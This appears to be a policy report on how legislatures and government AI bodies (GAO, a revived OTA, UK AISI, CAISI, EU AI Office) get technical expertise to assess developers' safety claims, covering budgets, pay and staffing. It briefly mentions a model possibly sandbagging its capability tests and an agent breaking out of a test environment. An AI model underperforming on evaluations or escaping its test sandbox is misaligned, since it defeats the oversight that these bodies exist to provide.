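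GAO created a larger science and technology team in January 2019. The team started with 49 people, planned to grow to between 100 and 140, and later passed 100. GAO told Duffany in September 2025 that it had published close to 40 technology assessments since 2019, or about six a year. OTA was completing 15 to 20 a year in the early 1980s. GAO has also added short explainers for busy members, including a two-page one on AI agents, which may be enough for members to understand a developer's claim about its agents but not to criticise it.

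The National Academy of Public Administration reviewed these arrangements for Congress in 2019. It recommended strengthening GAO and CRS and creating a small office, led by a congressional science adviser, to help committees recruit experts and to watch for emerging issues. It attributed much of the problem to Congress's limited capacity to absorb advice, which depends on members' own staff. The Academy did not evaluate a revival of OTA, because Congress had spent so long building up GAO instead. Michael McCord, a member of its panel, said a revival would not be a terrible idea but questioned whether Congress would sustain it. Two advocacy groups, the Lincoln Network and Demand Progress, doubted that the culture of GAO, an audit agency, could adapt to questions about values and the distant future.

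Some European parliaments have organised the same work differently. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, mainly writes briefings of a few pages for members of both Houses. In January 2025 it published two on AI in mental healthcare, one of them about ethics and regulation. A research institute in Karlsruhe has run the German Bundestag's technology assessment office under contract since 1990, so the analysts are not parliamentary employees. Several European offices also ask panels of lay people to study a technology and give their judgement, a practice that Sclove wanted the United States to copy.

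Short briefings address the complaint about slowness but lose much of the depth that made OTA's reports useful in a dispute. The British office also does not test frontier models, so Parliament depends on UK AISI, part of the executive, for test results. Congress was in a similar position in 1972, when Mosher complained that it depended on executive experts.

### The position in late 2026

GAO's budget is part of a dispute that has little to do with technology. GAO has accused the Trump administration of breaking budget laws, and the White House budget office says GAO has no authority over it. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee advanced a bill that would cut GAO's funding by 25 per cent. Heller (2026), in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*, reports that Senate Republicans' draft of 12 November would instead give it $860 million, nearly 6 per cent more than in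 fiscal 2026. A temporary funding law runs until 11 December. GAO has had no permanent head since Gene Dodaro retired in 2025.

Even the $860 million GAO requested would fund only 3,210 full-time equivalents, 4.2 per cent fewer than in fiscal 2026, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Pledges Fraud Battle, Tech Advances With Higher 2027 Budget*. FedScoop's *GAO’s IT division has been ‘hard hit’ by departures* reports that almost 200 employees had already left after the previous year's funding fight. GAO still lists emerging science and technology among its five priorities. However, when the House proposed a deeper cut in 2025, Dodaro warned that GAO would have to stop all technical assistance to Congress and curtail its investment in science and technology. He had reason to describe the worst case because he was defending his agency's budget, but his warning suggests that this work would be among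 the areas cut.

This complicates the choice between a separate office and a team inside GAO. Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute wants an independent office with its own budget line. OTA had one, and Congress could close the office by cutting that line to zero. A team inside GAO is harder to single out for cuts, but it suffers when GAO's auditors anger a president or his party.

Members have tried repeatedly to bring OTA back. The table gives the main attempts since 2019.

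| Year | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | House approves $6 million for OTA | Final act includes no money |
| 2019 | Representative Mark Takano's bill to revive and rename OTA, with 51 co-sponsors | Did not advance |
| 2022 | Takano reintroduces the bill, with 31 co-sponsors | Did not advance |
| 2023 | Takano tries again, with 11 co-sponsors and a bipartisan Senate companion | Did not advance |
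| 2025 | 34 House Democrats request $6 million | OTA remains unfunded |
| 2026 | Takano's new bill, H.R. 10946, with four co-sponsors | Introduced 29 October |

Representative Bill Foster, who has long advocated reviving the office, co-sponsors the 2026 bill, and Jay Obernolte is its only Republican sponsor. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* describes a design that responds to several of the old criticisms. The new Congressional Office of Technology would answer requests for technical help within 14 days, and any member could submit a request without the board's approval. The director would publish how many requests for full assessments came from each party and how many the office completed. The office would have to coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid duplication.

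If the office already had the data, 14 days would be enough to explain an AI system card and perhaps to criticise it. Getting the data could be harder. The 1972 Act obliges executive departments to supply information, but not companies. If the new office kept the existing rules, it would need a subpoena from the board to compel a company, and with all twelve members voting that would take seven votes, including at least one from each party. The bill would let the office borrow scientists and engineers from universities and industry for up to a year. Those with recent experience of frontier models would often come from the developers, and the bill calls for measures to prevent or mitigate conflicts of interest.

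The bill specifies no funding. FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* gives the most recent funding request as $6 million. OTA's last full budget was $33.4 million in 2019 dollars, or about $234,000 for each of its 143 staff positions. At that rate, ignoring inflation since 2019, $6 million would pay for about 26 people.

The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Democrats, who have supplied most of the support for revival, will then control both chambers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). But Democrats also controlled both in 2007, when the Senate Appropriations Committee decided against a separate office because of budget constraints, and in 2022, when Takano's bill made no progress. The Administrative Conference is a more hopeful precedent. Congress revived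 it in 2009, 14 years after defunding it, with an appropriation of $1.5 million.

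## What surveys, hearings and experiments show about legislators

A revived technology office would help Congress only if members knew what to ask it and acted on the answers. Surveys, hearing records and experiments give some idea of how legislators would behave, but the surveys rely on what legislators report about themselves, and the experiments involve simpler decisions than whether an AI model is safe to release.

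### What legislators report about themselves

For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 US state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states replied, a response rate of about 2 per cent. The survey defined AI and then asked: "How much have you heard about artificial intelligence (AI) before today?", with four possible answers from "Nothing at all" to "A lot". This comes close to measuring knowledge, but a legislator who had read dozens of news stories could truthfully answer "A lot" without knowing how AI models are tested. The legislators who replied were probably also more interested in AI than those who didn't, and the survey took place before the release of ChatGPT.

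In a YouGov poll of British MPs for Appraise, a network for people who work on AI policy, 23 per cent felt they understood AI's implications for citizens and society, while 44 per cent felt optimistic about AI (*MP survey 2023*, 2023). At least a fifth of MPs were therefore optimistic about AI without feeling that they understood its implications. YouGov's *Civic Future MP polling* (2025) found that 32 per cent of the 108 MPs polled in January 2025 thought new members received enough training and preparation. That question was about an MP's job in general, so it is only indirect evidence about AI.

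Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports a 2026 survey in which six in ten US policymakers used AI at least once a day, and 42 per cent were most likely to turn to it for background research on policy. Policymakers do not learn to assess a system card by using a chatbot every day. Daily use may add to the information asymmetry, since some of what they read about AI comes from the developers' own products. In Ohio, 40 of the 132 state legislators answered an anonymous poll on 2 March. Most respondents used AI in their legislative work, but Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes continuing confusion over how to regulate it and who should do so.

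None of these surveys tested what legislators know, though a test would not be hard to write. It could show members OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra drew half as many flags as its predecessor and ask whether that means half as much harm. Without such a test, nobody can say whether the 23 per cent of MPs who felt they understood AI actually did, or whether some of the others underestimated their own understanding.

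The state survey is more informative about whether legislators want expertise. Nearly all respondents (96 per cent) agreed that AI needs careful management, and 65 per cent preferred to start regulating it immediately. But support for legislation to increase government capacity and expertise in AI was about 31 percentage points lower among Republicans than among Democrats. Only about 43 Democrats took part, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger, though chance alone is unlikely to explain it. When asked whom to listen to, Republicans also ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. Both parties ranked academics similarly and fairly high on AI's ethical effects and on national security.

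### Who speaks at hearings

Legislators often hear technical claims from witnesses, and the mix of witnesses can change completely from one bill to the next. In 2021 Colorado considered a bill on discrimination in insurance pricing, including pricing by algorithm. Jacobson and colleagues counted 14 business witnesses who opposed the bill or wanted radical changes: ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. Business supplied 54 per cent of these witnesses, and no academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote.

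A year later, Colorado considered limits on facial recognition in schools and policing. Six academics gave evidence on how well the technology worked and whether it was biased, and all supported the bill. Only two witnesses opposed it, one from a security industry association and one from Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition software. The bill won some Republican votes. The academics may have helped, but this bill also regulated public bodies, and the police were divided, whereas the insurance bill regulated private companies that were united against it.

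Some bills get no expert scrutiny. In 2019 an Illinois House committee approved, without debate or witnesses, a bill on the use of AI to assess video job interviews. When the bill reached the floor, Representative Davidsmeyer wanted to confirm that it only required employers to notify applicants. That was a sensible question about the bill's effect on employers, but the answer would not have shown whether the software worked.

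A 2019 Idaho bill originally required proof that the algorithms courts use to assess defendants before trial were free of bias. Its most active supporter was the head of a trade association for bail insurers, who stood to lose business if courts relied on such algorithms instead of bail. A representative of defence lawyers called the danger theoretical. Legislators also doubted that anyone could carry out the required validation. They dropped that requirement and instead made all documents about the algorithms open to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets. The amended bill passed unanimously. A legislature that cannot judge a system can still make it possible for others to do so, but this works only if someone qualified examines the system.

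In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus testified at a US Senate hearing on AI oversight. Mittelsteadt (2023), in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, describes uncertain senators looking to the three for solutions and calls them all computer scientists, though Marcus trained as a cognitive scientist and Montgomery as a lawyer. Altman and Montgomery worked for companies that the senators might regulate. Altman proposed licensing powerful models, and by the end of the month Pennsylvania legislators had introduced a bill to study the idea. Mittelsteadt concedes that nobody can measure such influence, but the episode shows how quickly a developer's proposal can reach a legislature.

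### Whether information changes what politicians do

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails contained expert information, others told a story, and the control emails only described the think tank. Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent over the control emails and stories raised it by 34 per cent, and Schiff and Schiff judged the two equally effective. These are relative increases, so if 50 in every 1,000 offices had engaged with the control email, 64 would have engaged with the expert information.

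Engagement in this experiment meant clicking a link, or signing up for or attending a webinar. A click does not show whether anyone in the office understood or believed the material. Offices in more professional legislatures, which generally have more staff and longer sessions, engaged more, as did offices in states with less experience of AI policy. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, LSE, 2024) advises people on either side of the debate not to rely on facts alone, advice that developers' lobbyists can follow as easily as anyone else.

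An experiment by Adam Zelizer comes closer to measuring an effect on decisions. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) studied 76 legislators in a US state whose legislature is part-time and has few staff. For each legislator, Zelizer picked four of 16 bills about military veterans at random and discussed them in person, using a short written summary of the problem, the current law, the proposed change and its cost. He held these meetings himself while working for a caucus of legislators interested in veterans' issues, as he explains in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*.

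Legislators co-sponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills that Zelizer had discussed with them and 8.1 per cent of the rest. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.1 to 9.6 percentage points. Differences in ideology or ambition between legislators cannot explain the result, because each legislator received briefings on some bills and not on others.

The briefings worked mainly on legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's other bills. This is consistent with Crawford and Sobel's model, in which information passes more easily between people with similar aims. Zelizer treats the pattern cautiously, because he could randomise the briefings but not the legislators' sympathies. If the pattern holds for AI, a neutral briefing on a safety bill would mostly persuade members already inclined to support it.

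One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error, which the briefings criticised. Among legislators who were not briefed on that bill, 93 per cent voted for it. Support was about 17 percentage points lower among those who were briefed. Zelizer finds this reassuring because legislators responded to a defect in the bill. But the sponsor had corrected the error by the time of the vote, so the briefed legislators may have been acting on outdated information. Briefings on frontier AI would often be out of date too. The finding also rests on one bill, which Zelizer picked out after the event.

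Veterans' bills were an unusually favourable subject for a neutral adviser because none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans. An adviser on AI would have to compete with well-funded companies, though there is some evidence that neutral staff can do so successfully. *Limits of Lobbying* covers four experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018, in which a nonpartisan staff member influenced legislators more than a citizen advocate or professional lobbyists did.

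The same legislature had earlier abolished a joint committee that was its own source of expertise on veterans, as part of a wider reorganisation. The median House member had co-sponsored 12.5 per cent of veterans' bills in the previous assembly and co-sponsored 4.7 per cent afterwards. In the Senate, the median fell from 15.9 to 10.5 per cent. Bills on other subjects showed no comparable fall. Unlike the closure of OTA, the committee's abolition had a measurable effect, but this does not prove that lawmaking got worse, since a legislature can pass good laws with fewer co-sponsors.

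An adviser may not need to reach every member. Further experiments in *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow* (Zelizer, 2019) indicate that legislators copy colleagues, so changing one person's mind can change several votes. A few well-informed committee members could therefore improve decisions across a chamber. Their mistakes would spread the same way, and a company that wanted to mislead the chamber would have fewer people to persuade.

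The best evidence that research can change policy itself comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors at a national convention to a 45-minute session about trials in which reminder letters had persuaded more people to pay their taxes. About 38 per cent of those invited attended. When the researchers surveyed municipal officials 15 to 24 months later, 32 per cent of municipalities in the control group were using such letters. Attending the session raised the probability of using them by 10 percentage points. If the invitation had no effect on mayors who stayed away, inviting a mayor raised that probability by about four points on average.

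This is a real change in policy, and it lasted more than a year. The session may have worked by reminding mayors about tax collection or by telling them that the letters existed, although mayors did not also adopt another common tax policy. Reminder letters are cheap and simple, and the trials presented at the session had consistent results. A legislator deciding whether to restrict a model would have to weigh conflicting test results, and a wrong decision would have much worse consequences.

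In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues examined how 764 Brazilian officials, mostly mayors, weighed evidence on programmes for young children. Officials could give up lottery tickets to learn a study's result, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36. They valued large studies more than small ones and changed their estimates more after reading the large ones. Many could therefore recognise that larger studies are more reliable without being statisticians. However, they seemed to give sample size less weight than a statistician would, and about a quarter did not change their estimates at all.

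### Technical deference and the choice between experts

Mittelsteadt, himself a computer scientist, objects that American officials already defer too much to technologists. Representative Ted Lieu, for example, has argued that "legislators lack the necessary knowledge to set laws and guidelines" for AI and should leave the details to an expert agency. By Mittelsteadt's count, 22 of the 26 members of the White House's AI advisory committee in 2023 were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives. He argues that such people know how models work but have no special authority on jobs, copyright, education or the law.

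Mittelsteadt's main example is a task force that Congress created to plan a shared computing resource for AI researchers. Congress required the task force's 12 leaders to be technical experts. Their 104-page final report described the proposed service in detail but, he says, gave only two paragraphs to the problem it was supposed to solve. The central issue was whether the cost of computing kept newcomers out of AI, a question for economists. He thinks the task force assumed a barrier that in most cases does not exist.

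The example supports adding economists to such a body, but it does not show that government has too many technologists, and Mittelsteadt agrees that in most cases it has too few. His figures also group independent scientists with company executives. Deferring to executives is a problem mainly because of their interests, and a technologist with no stake in the company could help a legislator resist their influence. Economists and lawyers are essential for deciding how to respond to a dangerous capability, but they cannot determine whether a test would have detected it.

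A related objection is that legislators lack the incentive to learn. *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla, 2018) reports a field experiment in which most state legislators did not care about learning public opinion. If they neglect information that could help them win elections, they may have even less interest in how to evaluate an AI model. Incentives also seem to matter in Zelizer's data, where legislators with more veterans in their districts co-sponsored more veterans' bills. Few members have a comparable group of voters to reward them for understanding AI evaluations.

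The experiments suggest that information matters as well. Zelizer's briefings changed legislators' positions without changing what they stood to gain from voters. In Brazil, mayors who could not run again appeared just as likely to attend the session and adopt the letters as mayors who faced re-election. Better incentives might lead more legislators to seek advice, but those legislators would still need someone able to give it.

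A legislator who relies on experts must decide which ones to believe. OpenAI and Sequitur Research, for example, got conflicting results when they tested GPT-6.2 Astra's biological capabilities. A legislator hearing from both could ask who paid for each test, what access the testers had and whether their earlier warnings had proved correct. Asking these questions takes no technical training, and the answers might be enough to expose a weak witness.

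They would not be enough if both witnesses were honest and competent but disagreed about whether the model had been sandbagging. Milgrom and Roberts's model suggests that hearing from rival parties does not reliably protect an unsophisticated decision-maker. The member would need an adviser with no stake in the answer who could question both witnesses about their methods. The adviser would have to be able to criticise technical claims that the member would only need to understand. One such adviser, hired permanently or borrowed through a fellowship, could serve all the members of a committee.

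## Staff, pay and budgets at the government AI bodies

Specialists who can find weaknesses in a developer's safety claims could usually earn much more working for the developer. UK AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office all need such people, but they differ widely in what they can pay, whom they may hire and how secure their funding is. They release figures irregularly, so the dates in the table vary. A dash means there is no reliable public count.

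| | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total staff | About 250 (August 2025) | – | More than 140 (mid-2026) |
| Technical staff | More than 100 (June 2026) | – | Most of the 40 or so in the safety unit (mid-2026) |
| Budget | £66 million a year, about $89 million (June 2026) | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan (fiscal 2026) | €46.5 million, probably start-up funding (autumn 2025) |
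| Pay | £65,000 to £145,000 for most technical offers (August 2026) | No published range; $195,200 is the top of the general federal scale (2025) | About $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed (autumn 2025) |
| Nationality | Almost any for technical roles, civil service rules for others (November 2026) | US federal hiring rules | EU citizens only (2026) |

### How UK AISI pays above the civil service scale

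UK AISI had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. By June 2026 it claimed more than 100 technical staff on its website, an increase of about a tenth or more. In May, Satariano and Mozur's *مختبر بريطاني متطور يرصد المخاطر الكامنة في الذكاء الاصطناعي* gave a figure of about 100 for the whole institute. That figure probably covers only technical staff, since nothing else suggests that UK AISI had lost more than half its people.

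The AI Security Institute competes for these people by adding a technical allowance to a civil service base salary. In August 2026 it advertised for someone to manage research programmes in its cyber team, a job that requires fluency in frontier AI but not a background as a machine learning researcher. The advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, lists the full pay scale and says that most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000.

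| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance makes up 39 per cent of the lowest salary and 49 per cent of the highest. The AI Security Institute tells applicants that the allowance is an ordinary part of their pay, which they can spend as they like. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so the difference in pay between them comes entirely from the allowance. This presumably lets the institute reward a leading researcher without creating a more senior civil service post.

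The allowance does not count towards the pension. The institute contributes 28.97 per cent of base salary, or about £21,600 a year at Level 7. At the same rate, the contribution on the full £145,000 would be about £42,000. The scheme is therefore cheaper for the government than an equivalent rise in base pay, and less generous to staff than the headline salary suggests. It also does not change other features of the civil service. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* mentions rigid promotion structures as a source of frustration.

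UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Staff in other roles must meet the civil service's nationality requirements. Xander Davies, an American who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards to find weaknesses, took the job after graduating from Harvard instead of taking one in San Francisco.

Security clearance can still keep foreign experts out of some of the work. The institute's careers page says that the two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest level at least ten. The August advertisement is stricter, normally requiring five years. GovInsider reports that these rules can prevent experts who are new to the country from sharing what they know in classified settings. An institute might therefore employ the right person to interpret a dangerous result but be unable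 to include them when officials discuss it.

### CAISI's two budget figures

Congress appropriated $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at about $15 million because it also counts half of a $10 million loan spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for agencies' technology projects. It predates CAISI's current duties, but IFP includes it because the money pays for similar work, such as building tools to evaluate AI models.

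The higher figure better reflects what CAISI could spend in fiscal 2026. That fiscal year and the loan period both ended on 30 September. The White House requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, but so far only the temporary funding law is in force. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* still gave the allocation as $10 million a year.

Estimates of how far CAISI's funding lags behind its British counterpart's differ mostly because some use CAISI's operating budget and others use its appropriation. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* equates £120 million with $161 million. At that rate, UK AISI's £66 million is worth about $89 million, or 5.9 times CAISI's operating budget and 8.9 times its appropriation. AP describes the US allocation as about one-eighth of the UK budget, perhaps because it used a different exchange rate.

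Some larger sums for UK AISI should not be compared with an annual appropriation. Mint's *AI oversight* mentions £240 million that the institute received from the government in 2025. That would last more than three and a half years at £66 million a year, so it probably covers several years' work. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, as AFP reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the institute spent the new money evenly over three years, its budget would rise to £106 million a year, about 14 times CAISI's appropriation.

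CAISI's budget also gives a rough idea of its size. In costing the work that the White House has assigned to CAISI, IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 per person and a total cost of about $350,000 including overheads. At that cost, $15 million would support at most 42 people and $10 million at most 28, with nothing left for computing. UK AISI's budget would support about 253 staff at the same cost per person, close to the 250 it reported. The estimate for CAISI could still be well off, because its salaries may be lower and it can borrow staff from other agencies.

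### Four changes at the top

Collin Burns was director of CAISI for only a few days in April 2026. He was forced out after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall, a science administrator who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over and resigned in July. Arvind Raman, who heads CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), then became acting director while keeping his main job.

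A Commerce Department official said everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was temporary (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). If so, his departure was less of a setback than it looked, but CAISI has had no permanent director since Burns. Raman was already assessing candidates in July, but the post was still empty in November.

The treatment of Burns shows a problem that higher salaries would not solve. An official who assesses a former employer may favour it or hope to return to it, so the White House had some reason for caution. But many of the people who know how frontier models work learned this at a developer. The US institute took a different view in 2024, when it made Paul Christiano its head of AI safety. Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, count such hires from leading developers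 among the early successes of the British and American institutes.

By October, when further staff losses were reported, the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. AP later cited two former officials who described an informal arrangement in which CAISI officials report to a White House office.

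Some of the people AP interviewed expect CAISI to gain prominence and perhaps money from being closer to the president. Others fear that the White House will alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Both could happen, because political leaders can more easily consult and overrule technical staff who work near them. In the meantime, CAISI, which has perhaps a few dozen people, would lose three of its most senior staff.

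UK AISI's leadership changed almost as much in 2026. In June its interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. Henry de Zoete was director by early September, and by the end of November he shared the title with Nate Burnikell (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, became vice-chair on 23 September (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, Cabinet Office, 2026). Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist in June, had left that post by November. The institute did at least fill its top job and keep some of its experienced staff.

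### How many people oversee frontier models in Brussels

The EU AI Office has six units, and unit A3, on AI safety, oversees the most capable models. Counts of the unit's staff vary slightly. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported 36 on 28 July 2026, and Politico reported 37 a few days later, according to ot.gr's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026). Earlier in the year, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament that the office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in the safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

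One person joining could explain the difference between 36 and 37. Virkkunen's figure differs by more, but a few departures would explain that, as would counting trainees or national experts on loan. On any of these counts, roughly a quarter of the office works on the safety of the most advanced models. The rest handle the other parts of the AI Act and promote AI in Europe.

On 31 July, AP reported that the EU was expanding the office with "an additional 38 people" to monitor AI companies. AP may have been counting people already there, because 38 is very close to the size of the existing safety unit and AP also described the whole team as new. Adding the 38 to the 37 could therefore count the same people twice. If all 38 were new, the office would have grown to almost 180 people.

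The office has probably been growing more slowly than it planned. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and intended to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. Virkkunen gave her figure of "more than 140" several months after that deadline. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 people.

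### Why the EU AI Office hires slowly

The European Commission pays staff by fixed grades, so managers have little room to improve an offer to a particular engineer. Transformer found job postings at the Commission's AI Office with salaries between $55,000 and $120,000. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that these salaries would be good in almost any other sector but could not compete in AI.

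Pay is probably not the main reason UK AISI has hired more quickly. At the October 2026 exchange rate, the EU's top figure of $120,000 falls within Level 4 of the British scale. EU staff also pay little tax, so they may take home more than a British counterpart on the same gross salary. The UK's pay advantage is clearest for senior specialists, who can earn up to £145,000 in London.

The citizenship rule has a more obvious effect, because it excludes most of the world's AI researchers regardless of pay. Davies could not lead a team in Brussels unless he also held an EU passport. Siddhi Pal of the European think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent was very small, and that many of those in demand move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris. The office is also under some pressure to balance its staff among the 27 member states, which narrows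 the choice further. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thinks this is an unwritten political preference.

The hiring procedure takes a long time. In summer 2026 the Commission invited applications for about 40 contract posts to enforce the AI Act during 2027. According to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), candidates register in a central EU recruitment database and separately send the AI Office a form by 8 September. When a vacancy arises, officials search the forms for the best matches and may invite those people to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both, but passing the test does not guarantee a job.

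Someone who applied on the last day could wait from four months to well over a year to start. In the ten weeks after the application deadline, OpenAI moved from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, told Transformer in 2025 that some candidates had taken other jobs while waiting to hear from the office.

Successful applicants will get a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to a maximum of six years. That may suit a researcher who wants to work in government for a while, but it offers little security to someone who would have to leave a permanent job and move to Brussels. The posts also depend on the EU's 2027 budget, and the Commission can postpone or cancel the recruitment. The call serves both the compliance unit and the safety unit, and it covers lawyers, operations staff and paralegals as well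 as technology specialists, so not all 40 posts will go to people who can test a model.

### The long vacancies

The AI Office's safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, and Lucilla Sioli, who runs the whole office, filled in. During that time, the unit had to help produce the code of practice that tells developers how to comply with the AI Act, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025.

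In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official who had worked on telecoms policy and mobile roaming charges. tportal notes that he has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety. An experienced official may still be a reasonable choice for a unit that will have to open cases, defend its decisions and work with the Commission's lawyers, but he needs reliable technical colleagues. One is Simon Möller, who came from Google and appeared with him at an AI safety event in London as the unit's lead on the subject.

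The office also took a long time to find a lead scientific adviser, whose job is to help it evaluate general-purpose models. Petropoulos and Reddel complained in 2024 that the post was still empty more than 100 days after the office began work. They urged the Commission to hire externally because they doubted that any EU institution already employed a suitable scientist. Applications closed that December, but the office still had no adviser in autumn 2025. An adviser might have helped to recruit others, since good researchers often choose a job for the people they will work with.

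Some of those who joined have since left. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as an outside contractor, joined the unit in early 2025 and had left by August 2026. Transformer identified at least two people who moved from the AI Office to UK AISI during 2025, though Friederike Grosse-Holz had earlier moved from UK AISI to the AI Office. In a unit of 37, a few departures can remove most of the expertise in a subject such as biological risk.

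### Public salaries and developer salaries

Transformer reported in autumn 2025 that technical staff at the top AI companies could easily earn seven-figure dollar packages, and in a few cases hundreds of millions. A $1 million package is about five times the top UK AISI salary and more than eight times the top of the EU range. It is also about five times the federal salary in IFP's costing, although IFP says NIST has special authority to pay senior researchers more.

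These multiples are approximate. Transformer's figure is a journalist's summary, not a payroll survey, and pay packages of this kind usually include shares, which may lose value. Many people with useful skills have never had an offer of that size. The problem is most serious when recruiting from the small group who have recently trained or tested frontier models, because the developers are their obvious alternative employers.

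The government AI bodies could not match the developers' pay on their present budgets. Ten people at $1 million each would use up CAISI's entire appropriation. Kratsios told Congress in July that testing specialists could easily earn more in the private sector, and that CAISI should recruit them for limited "tours of duty". UK AISI has attracted some of these specialists for far less than a developer would pay, but it also offers early access to unreleased models, freedom to publish and a chance to influence policy. A public body that lacks those attractions would probably have to pay more to hire the same people.

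### What the staff numbers leave out

A count of technical staff does not show whether they have the right skills. According to Virkkunen, most people in the EU's safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. They should be well placed to investigate an agent that breaks out of a test environment, but they may need help to judge whether a model gives useful advice on growing a virus. UK AISI employs former researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which is encouraging but does not guarantee that they will spot the flaw in a particular system card.

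A body's size is also a poor guide to which models its staff can examine. The EU safety unit is less than half the size of UK AISI's technical team, yet since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses, while UK AISI gets early access by agreement. In the United States, the agency that protects critical infrastructure from cyberattacks still had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos weeks after its release, according to IFP, and hiring more engineers would not have changed that.

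Computing power varies even more than staff numbers. UK AISI has priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. Repeating OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol would cost roughly $1 million, which is about 1 per cent of UK AISI's annual budget and 10 per cent of CAISI's appropriation. CAISI could therefore afford very few tests on that scale, even if it had the staff to run them.

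A large expert staff also does not ensure that its knowledge reaches the people who need it. CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in 2026. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked in July to meet UK AISI as part of an inquiry into AI and the future of work. It waited almost two months for a reply, and the institute then proposed a date in the parliamentary recess, when members would be away.

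## How accurate company-supplied reports are in other regulated industries

None of the government AI bodies can repeat every test a developer runs, so each has to decide how much to trust developers' reports. In the cheap talk example, that depended on how biased the developer was. Nobody appears to have measured this bias in system cards, but economists have measured bias in reports from factories and banks, and official inquiries have reconstructed one aviation failure in detail.

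### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced a scheme under which heavily polluting plants hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could lose their licence for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years running. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

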